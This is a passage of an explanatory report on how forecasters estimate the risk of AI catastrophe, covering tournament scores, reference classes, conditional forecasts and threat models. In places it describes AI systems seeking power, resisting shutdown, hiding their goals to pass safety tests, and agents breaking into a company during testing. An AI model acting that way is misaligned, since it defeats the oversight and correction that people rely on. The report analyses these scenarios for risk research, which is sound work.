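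By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. In September 2025 the institute published the scores, which it summarises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

| AI result that occurred | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
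|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of these results favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the four factors, which gives about 65 to 1, would overstate the evidence because the results aren't independent. Faster general progress in AI would raise all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

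The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their more accurate AI forecasts may reflect a general expectation of rapid change as well as knowledge of the subject.

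Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

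A method that predicts no change, or that current trends will continue, did as well on short-term questions as the people whose judgement about extinction we are supposed to trust because of their scores. That method would put the risk of extinction by AI at zero, since humanity has survived every year so far. Its success on short-term questions gives us little reason to accept that estimate, and the same applies to the forecasters' estimates.

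The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which would hide any real correlation. Even a strong correlation would have settled the matter only if forecasting the price of hydrogen two years ahead takes the same skill as judging whether people will keep control of superintelligent machines.

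The next large group of XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he affirms it, the result will favour the experts' view of the speed of AI progress by nine to one.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

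More recent forecasts have mostly been too low as well. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Advances that the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

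Todd was a panellist in LEAP, the institute's monthly survey, and was more bullish than most. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The worst miss was on the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. In December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of that difficulty until about 2054. AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

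Todd attributes the errors partly to misunderstanding how benchmark scores rise. On the curve AI has been following, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%. Todd was also unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Other forecasters did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, one survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%), 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI, but their large errors have usually been underestimates.

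This is a good reason to expect powerful systems sooner and to give less weight to low estimates that depend on slow progress. But going by the medians from the institute's 2026 survey, even someone who went from being sure of slow progress to being sure of rapid progress would raise their estimate of the risk only fivefold, to 10%, which is still far below the 95% that some people give. Capability forecasts concern what AI can do, and none of the forecasts Todd scored was about whether AI systems would turn on people or whether anyone could stop them.

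The answer also depends on how governments, companies and the public react, which even the best forecasters of AI progress have a poor record of predicting. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that most of its technical predictions came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering and later become agents. Most of its political and cultural predictions failed, including a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological zones. *AI 2027*, a later scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with others, shows the same pattern. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and they still compete with one another. Someone with an excellent record on benchmarks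 could therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting whether the United States and China will agree to slow down.

### Scoring people on what others will say

Researchers cannot wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they have looked for a score they can calculate now. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into two independent teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

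The idea is that careful people who can't communicate will do best by working out the truth, because they expect other careful people to end up there. This doesn't follow automatically. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search, and no one would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three will always do the research, and expects anyone who does it to arrive at 500 million, the other two have to do it as well to match.

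In an experiment on questions with known answers, Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper score or a control group with no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody could score those estimates in the normal way, because each policy either happened or didn't, so deaths could not be observed both with and without it.

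The method fails for AI risk because it assumes that careful people will reach the same answer. A worried expert predicting the superforecasters' median for extinction would win by writing a number near 0.38% while still believing 20%, so the prize would go to whoever best understood the other team. If each team included people from both camps, the medians would be close and easy to predict, but they would depend on how many people the organisers had invited from each camp. The question about LEAP panellists' votes has a similar weakness, because people can forecast a vote well without knowing whether the voters are right.

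The scheme also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger, Monrad and colleagues respond to this objection by proposing large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. That works for an obscure newspaper article, but less well for an unpublished test result inside an AI company. If each person has a 1% chance of finding the result, the whole team misses it 61% of the time, and an employee who knows about it would do better to ignore it.

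Reciprocal scoring can still make people think harder and take opposing views seriously, but it cannot show which camp's median is closer to the truth.

### AI forecasters

AI systems are now among the best forecasters, so they might seem able to settle a dispute between two groups of people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. In September they finished first and second. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an *Economist* article on their success, raises the question of whether forecasting has limits that neither people nor AI can pass.

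The Cup can't answer that question for events decades away. Metaculus (2026) releases a new batch of topical questions each week, and the autumn season lasts about four months. Other comparisons also use short-term questions, and people and machines perform about equally well on them. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026.

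Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute that runs ForecastBench has acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

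Another of the company's objections, that a model can copy market prices, matters more for AI risk. When the institute gave an earlier model, GPT-4.5, the prices from prediction markets, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Copying is sensible when thousands of people have bet money on a question that will soon have an answer. For extinction, there is no good market price to copy, but an AI system's training data probably included Ord, Yudkowsky and the XPT report. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook's estimate of under 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 may be partly an average of the human opinions that we wanted to use it to judge between.

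Like humans, AI forecasters are also weak at forecasting AI itself. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. By September, AI had produced a computer-checked solution to one. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions (how likely one event is if another happens) than on ordinary ones. Newer systems are probably better, but many questions about AI risk are conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if progress is rapid.

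Even people who admire these systems hesitate to trust them on such questions. The blogger Scott Alexander asked two of them how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander admits that he has not given up hope and that he places the question outside the range of things such systems are probably good at. Anyone who dislikes an AI system's estimate of extinction can make the same excuse, and no existing record would show that they were wrong.

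The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to try to measure how forecasting skill declines on harder kinds of question. Alexander explains that researchers can replay a game many times from the same starting point and count how often each outcome occurs. They can also load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. These runs give them the thousands of cases needed to check a one-in-a-thousand forecast about the game. Finding out how well a forecaster who passes that check would predict the real world's long-run risks would still require the real-world record that nobody has.

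## What can an estimate rest on when the systems do not yet exist?

Forecasters who have no record of an event usually choose a set of similar past events, called a reference class, and find its base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces this method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum. The team expected to need about two years but took about eight. One member knew that similar teams had needed at least seven years and that many had given up, but he had not thought to apply this to his own team.

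Estimating from similar past cases works well for curriculum and railway projects because people have finished many of them. For AI, people disagree about which past cases are similar.

### Which past cases count?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the XPT, 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI debated 11 who were concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Participants also mentioned the Industrial Revolution and the Y2K bug.

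The table gives rough base rates for the main candidates. For records that contain no extinctions, it gives the highest rate still plausible given the record, calculated with the rule of three.

| Reference class | Record | Rate it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Major new technologies | No human extinctions | Below 3% per technology if 100 count as major, below 0.03% if 10,000 do |
| Years of human existence | No extinction in about 300,000 years | Below 0.08% per 75 years |
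| Mass-death events | Perhaps one in the past 1,000 years that killed a tenth of humanity within five years (the Black Death) | About 7% per 75 years, from all causes |
| Large mammals after modern humans spread | About a fifth of genera lost in Africa, over four-fifths in Australia and South America | 20% to almost 90% |
| All mammal species since 1500 | 1–2% extinct | 1–2% over five centuries |
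| Predictions of human extinction | None came true | Zero |

A historical record without an extinction is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would survive to record one. If ten civilisations developed dangerous technologies and nine died out, people in the tenth would still see no extinction in their own history. Likewise, past predictions of human extinction must have been wrong if anyone is alive to check them. But a high risk should also have produced disasters that killed a large part of humanity, and there have been very few.

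Predictions of smaller disasters are easier to check, but the outcome can still be hard to interpret. One sceptic cited Y2K as a false alarm. Most computers kept working on 1 January 2000, but companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, so people still argue about whether the warnings were wrong or the repairs prevented widespread failures.

The comparison with other species gives the most alarming figures and the widest range. Researchers still dispute how many large mammals died out because of humans and how many because of a changing climate. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of the risk from AI after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct since humans appeared. A sceptic pointed out that no society has ever tried to wipe out cockroaches. People also design AI systems, test them and decide when to release them, whereas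 mammoths had no such control over humans.

Even thousands of past cases may not help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Their death tolls follow a power law, so the probability of exceeding a given toll, plotted against that toll, forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic scales. Extending the line to a death toll of all humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next 50 years.

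titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the line has to continue for another seven. Its slope also changed during the 50 years, with an exponent that varied between 1.5 and 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion, nearly as wide as the range among the XPT's superforecasters. A similar line drawn through deaths caused by AI would rest on far fewer cases. It would probably suggest a tiny risk, but only from the kind of AI that has existed so far.

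### Why the data do not pick a reference class

Insurers also have to choose which group to compare a person with, but they can test their choice. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to three groups with different death rates, and an insurer can check which combination of these facts best predicted deaths among thousands of earlier customers. Nobody can do this for superintelligent AI, because none exists yet. To choose a broader class, a person must already have a view about which features matter. AI belongs with engines if the feature that matters is that people build it, but with humans among the mammoths if what matters is that it may become smarter than those around it.

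Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) describes Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it, not just those that define probability as a frequency. People who treat a probability as a degree of belief still have to decide which past cases should shape that belief.

People who average the reference classes can still disagree about how to weight them. Suppose the record of new technologies suggests a risk of 0.1% and the record of displaced species suggests 50%. Someone who gives the species record a weight of 10% arrives at 5.1%, and someone who gives it 1% arrives at 0.6%. To reach one in a million, someone would have to give it a weight below one in 500,000 and also think the record of technologies suggests a risk far below 0.1%. That is hard to justify when the data don't show which class fits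 better. A concerned participant in the study argued that because different reference classes suggest different starting points, people should doubt any extremely confident one, and this reasoning also counts against starting at 99%.

### When to depart from a base rate

The case for starting from base rates anyway is that people forecast worse without them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that, among equally skilled forecasters, those who compare a project with past ones are much more likely to be realistic than those who reason from its details. Someone who reasons from details can easily imagine one path to a disaster but will struggle to think of everything that could interrupt it.

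A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* listed things that have never happened, such as a cheap, easily copied technology killing over a million people, or a supply chain running entirely without people. The reader suggested that sceptics can simply point to this record, whereas worried people have to explain why the future will be different. Another reader replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so needing one is a reason for doubt.

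Both groups in the study agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone after humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that people would go on surviving alongside machines cleverer than themselves.

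The case for departing from base rates is that they depend on the conditions that produced them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* acknowledges that comparisons with the past can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that choosing past cases to compare is harder when a project uses new technology. In early 1945, the largest bombs ever dropped contained a few tonnes of explosive. A forecaster who relied on the history of bombs would have given almost no chance to a bomb equivalent to 20,000 tonnes, roughly the yield of the first nuclear test that July. Physicists had good reason to ignore that history because they had measured how uranium and plutonium behave.

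People who expect an AI catastrophe have no measurements of superintelligence. One sceptic said that theories usually fail in practice unless they are well grounded in mathematics, and theories of AI catastrophe mostly aren't. But the assumption that AI will turn out like earlier technologies is also a theory, and nobody has tested it on machines that outperform people at everything. The base rates are a good reason not to start out nearly certain of catastrophe, but they are too uncertain to support an estimate as low as one in a million.

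### Risk as a sum over scenarios

Instead of looking for past cases, forecasters can ask how capable AI will become and how dangerous it would be at each level. The overall risk is then a sum:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_i P(S_i) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid S_i)$$

Each S is a scenario, exactly one of the scenarios will happen, and the vertical bar means "given". The last term is a conditional forecast.

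The Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts in LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, both for slow progress up to 2030 (AI is a capable assistant to human workers) and for rapid progress (AI at least matches the best humans at mental and physical tasks). The institute's summary gives the experts' medians, but not the superforecasters':

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
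|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030 but only by five for 2100. The smaller effect for 2100 makes sense if AI that develops slowly until 2030 may still become just as powerful later.

To get an overall figure we also need the probability of each scenario. In February 2026, the panel's median expert gave slow progress 24%, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become 25%, 54% and 21%. The summary gives no risk for moderate progress, but if it were 5%, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be:

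$$0.25 \times 2\% + 0.54 \times 5\% + 0.21 \times 10\% \approx 5.3\%$$

If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the total risk is between 3.7% and 8%. (Medians don't strictly combine like this, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people.) The panel's superforecasters thought rapid progress a little less likely than the experts did, with a median of 15%. Combining their probabilities for the three scenarios with the experts' estimates of the risk in each gives a total of 5%. The two groups' different views on the speed of progress therefore change the total by only about 0.3 percentage points.

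Conditional forecasts may be less reliable than ordinary ones, and they are difficult to check. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, this was among the developments that would alarm them most. When they spent about an hour, the median participant said it would lower their estimate from 28.4% to 17%. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have expected such deaths to frighten governments into acting, while others may have taken them as a sign that people were already losing control.

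### Does disagreement about capability explain the gap?

We can test this with the XPT. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the economy just as profoundly. Hadshar and the institute give the medians for those who answered, including 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts. The last row below is calculated from the others using the formula above.

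| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| The same, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| The same, if it does not | 0.11% | 1% |

If the superforecasters had adopted only the experts' probability of AGI, their estimate would have risen from 0.225% to about 0.29%. Adopting only the experts' views of the danger would have raised it to 1.65%. So most of the gap came from disagreement about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of capability.

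The wording of the question mattered here as well. In the tournament itself, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, as Hadshar reports, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under the organisers' own definition. Fewer superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom, which may explain some of the difference, but they probably also expected him to apply a less demanding standard than the organisers' definition.

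LEAP recruited its own panel, so its results can't show whether the people from 2022 changed their minds. But its experts and superforecasters now largely agree about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI arrives, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Since both give a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century, each gives about a 40% chance that it will arrive by the date they expect.

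LEAP's superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% among the experts. Forecasters disagreed more about whether such a disaster could escalate to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier accidents to prompt new safeguards.

In another project, superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's argument about AI systems that seek power. According to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, they gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, three times the figure from the XPT's superforecasters, but gave an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by then only a 1% chance. The estimate in Carlsmith's report was 5%, and the superforecasters differed from him most on the later steps of the argument.

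The sceptical and concerned groups in the follow-up study agreed even more closely about capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet their final estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. If all of the danger comes from AI that powerful, dividing each group's catastrophe estimate by its capability estimate gives the risk once such AI exists, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

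However, the groups disagreed sharply about what would happen next. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. They argued that people might still be needed for many important tasks, that robots would lag behind, and that companies or governments might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world economic growth, from AI or any other cause, would exceed 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower figure for growth than every concerned participant.

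So disagreement about capability explains little of the gap if capability means matching people at most mental work, but more if it includes how much power AI gains afterwards. Even then, agreeing about capability might not bring the risk estimates closer. Of the 22 participants, ten thought growth above 15% would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as evidence that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as evidence that dangerous AI was coming.

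### How much of the variation is disagreement?

Forecasts can vary because people disagree with one another or because each person is unsure. Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid I)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid I])$$

Y is the quantity to forecast and I is a forecaster picked at random. The first term on the right is the average forecaster's own uncertainty, and the second is how much the forecasters' expected values differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) applied this approach to LEAP's first three waves, which covered AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption. Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement, so about half would have remained even if the experts had agreed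 on what to expect.

Another survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, asked economists and AI experts about AI's effects on the US economy, including what would happen if AI progress was rapid. This makes it possible to separate disagreement about the speed of progress from disagreement about its effects. The figures below are for forecasts of annual economic growth:

| Source of variation in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
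|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% | 69% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16% | 26% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 4% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.4% | 0.3% |

People disagreed far more about how a given level of AI would affect economic growth than about how likely rapid progress was. Forecasts of extinction show a similar pattern, although growth is much easier to study.

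The percentages themselves don't carry over to catastrophes. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the variance of one person's forecast is p(1 − p), where p is their probability. If one forecaster says 0.12% and another says 20%, disagreement accounts for only 11% of the total variance, even though the second estimate is 167 times the first. The variance from disagreement depends on the difference in percentage points, so that share would barely change if the lower estimate were one in a million.

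### Do today's models tell us about later ones?

Forecasters can at least measure what current models can do and extend the trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. When LEAP's eighth wave opened in April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. The groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between three and four hours. METR's update on 8 May, before the wave had closed, already put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. Forecasters have often underestimated such trends, but their forecasts can be checked against later measurements.

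No comparable scale shows how a system would behave once people could no longer stop it. Some sceptics in the follow-up study thought current models were still a good guide to later ones. One argued that later systems would probably acquire human values because they would learn from human data and develop from earlier AI systems. Another expected people to catch deceptive systems while they were still bad at deceiving. But other sceptics thought superintelligence would require fundamental breakthroughs. If they are right, the good behaviour of today's models is weaker evidence that later ones will be safe.

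Some concerned participants thought that current methods, with additions such as better long-term planning, could be enough to produce dangerous AI. On that view, today's models are relevant to an estimate, but their good behaviour isn't necessarily reassuring. One participant compared a model that imitates people to a person predicting what an animal will do, who can often be right without thinking like the animal. Similarly, a model could behave like a human throughout its training for reasons quite different from a human's, then act differently in a new situation.

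It is partly reasonable to treat a model's misbehaviour as a warning but discount its good behaviour because the model is too weak to show what later models will do. Suppose a current model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in a test if later systems will be dangerous, and a 5% chance if they will be safe. Misbehaviour then favours danger by 2 to 1, while good behaviour favours safety by only 95 to 90, or about 1.06 to 1. Because the second ratio is still above one, anyone who would become more worried after a bad result has to become at least slightly less worried after a good one. The concerned group accepted this, saying that they would worry less if several more years of progress produced no AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

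More capable models should provide better evidence about superintelligence, but they don't exist yet. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test directly whether AI would cause extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. The paper suggests also looking for theoretical ways to make progress, but the sceptics in the follow-up study trusted theoretical arguments least.

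## How do threat models turn the same facts into different probabilities?

Past cases and tests of today's models can't show how a superintelligent system would behave, so forecasters have to rely on threat models. A forecaster's threat model affects which facts alarm them and how many things they think would have to go wrong before a catastrophe.

The same event can push one person's estimate in both directions. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2026) took incidents like this as evidence against the idea that more intelligent systems will be more moral. But because companies and officials reacted quickly, he also raised his probability that people would spot and stop a dangerous system from 20% to 30%. Someone who thinks a superintelligent system would hide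 its intentions until nobody could stop it would find that reaction much less reassuring.

### Four accounts of what could happen

Many of the highest estimates come from people who worry about AI systems with goals that nobody intended. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI that can make plans, understands what it would gain from power over people, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Carlsmith argues that a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek power and resist shutdown, because doing so helps achieve many different goals (instrumental convergence). Such a system differs from radioactive contamination after a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the effort.

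Carlsmith doesn't assume that such a system would succeed. Smaller failures might come first, and companies and governments could respond by recalling products, changing the law or banning some systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose or check which goals the systems end up with. People evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, then invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI system could do well in training and later pursue something its developers never imagined. In their view, a superintelligent system like this would use the Earth's resources for its own ends, and people would not get a second attempt at getting its goals right.

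*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. In its scenario, companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. Governments now have to listen to their citizens to some extent because they need citizens' work, taxes and cooperation. Once AI does most of the work, that pressure weakens, and people may have too little influence left to restore it. Whether this counts as doom depends partly on a person's values. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, takes the utilitarian view that only pleasure and pain matter, and wouldn't mind AI running the world if it treated people well.

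AI could also cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what a malicious user wants. A group that wanted to kill millions of people with a pathogen would need access to a capable model, a way round its safeguards, the materials and skill to follow its advice, and a disease that spread faster than governments could contain it. Any one group could fail at any of these steps, but many groups could try and only one would have to succeed. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of at least one success would be almost 10%. Other researchers worry about a small group using AI to stage a coup.

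The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described AI in 2025 as a "normal technology". They expect organisations to take decades to reorganise around AI, however fast it improves. That leaves time to find faults, write rules and strengthen defences, and people decide along the way how much control to give AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to manage AI's dangers much as they have managed those of other technologies.

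People who hold these views can agree completely about what has happened and still disagree about what it means:

| Observation | Misaligned AI seeks power | People gradually lose influence | People misuse AI | AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents escape from a test and hack a company | A warning of worse to come | Little bearing | Worrying, because criminals could use the same skills | An accident that should lead to better security |
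| A new model passes its safety tests | Limited comfort, because it may be hiding its goals | Little bearing, because obedient AI also replaces people | Reassuring if it refuses to help attackers | Reassuring, though safety also depends on how people use it |
| Companies let AI make more decisions | More opportunities to take power | The main danger sign | Little bearing | Expected, and reversible if it goes badly |

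Accepting several of these accounts raises a person's total estimate. Someone who gave each of the first three a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and thought they were independent, would have a p(doom) of about 14%. Carlsmith's report estimates the risk from power-seeking AI alone. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed it, put that risk at 30% by 2070 and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

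### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith divided his argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Twelve reviewers published their own estimates, and the table includes those of Lifland, Thorstad, Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance. It also gives the median estimates of a group of superforecasters from 2023, reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

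| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Lifland | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
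| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 80% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | 5.1% | 0.4% | 30% | 0.00002% | 44% | 0.2% |
| **Overall estimate given** | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

For Carlsmith, the calculation is:

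$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

He didn't treat this figure as precise. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about. Half of the 12 reviewers gave 2% or less, and three gave 30% or more.

Lifland's final estimate was 74 times Garfinkel's, though they didn't disagree drastically on any single step. Their largest difference was on the third step, where Lifland's probability was five times Garfinkel's. On every other step they were within a factor of three. Lifland gave the higher probability every time, so the differences compounded.

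Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave almost the same answers to the first and last steps, but the probabilities they got by multiplying all the steps differ by a factor of about two million. Most of that gap comes from a 750-fold difference on how hard it is to build safe systems and a 190-fold difference on whether dangerous ones could disempower humanity. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power. Kokotajlo expected civilisation to respond badly, and thought there were many ways people might not get a useful warning.

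The superforecasters thought it fairly likely that companies would have the means and motive to build dangerous systems, but expected people to contain the damage. Their 40% on the last step is mostly a value judgment about how bad it would be for AI to rule instead of people. If Carlsmith used that 40% and kept his other numbers, his estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.2%.

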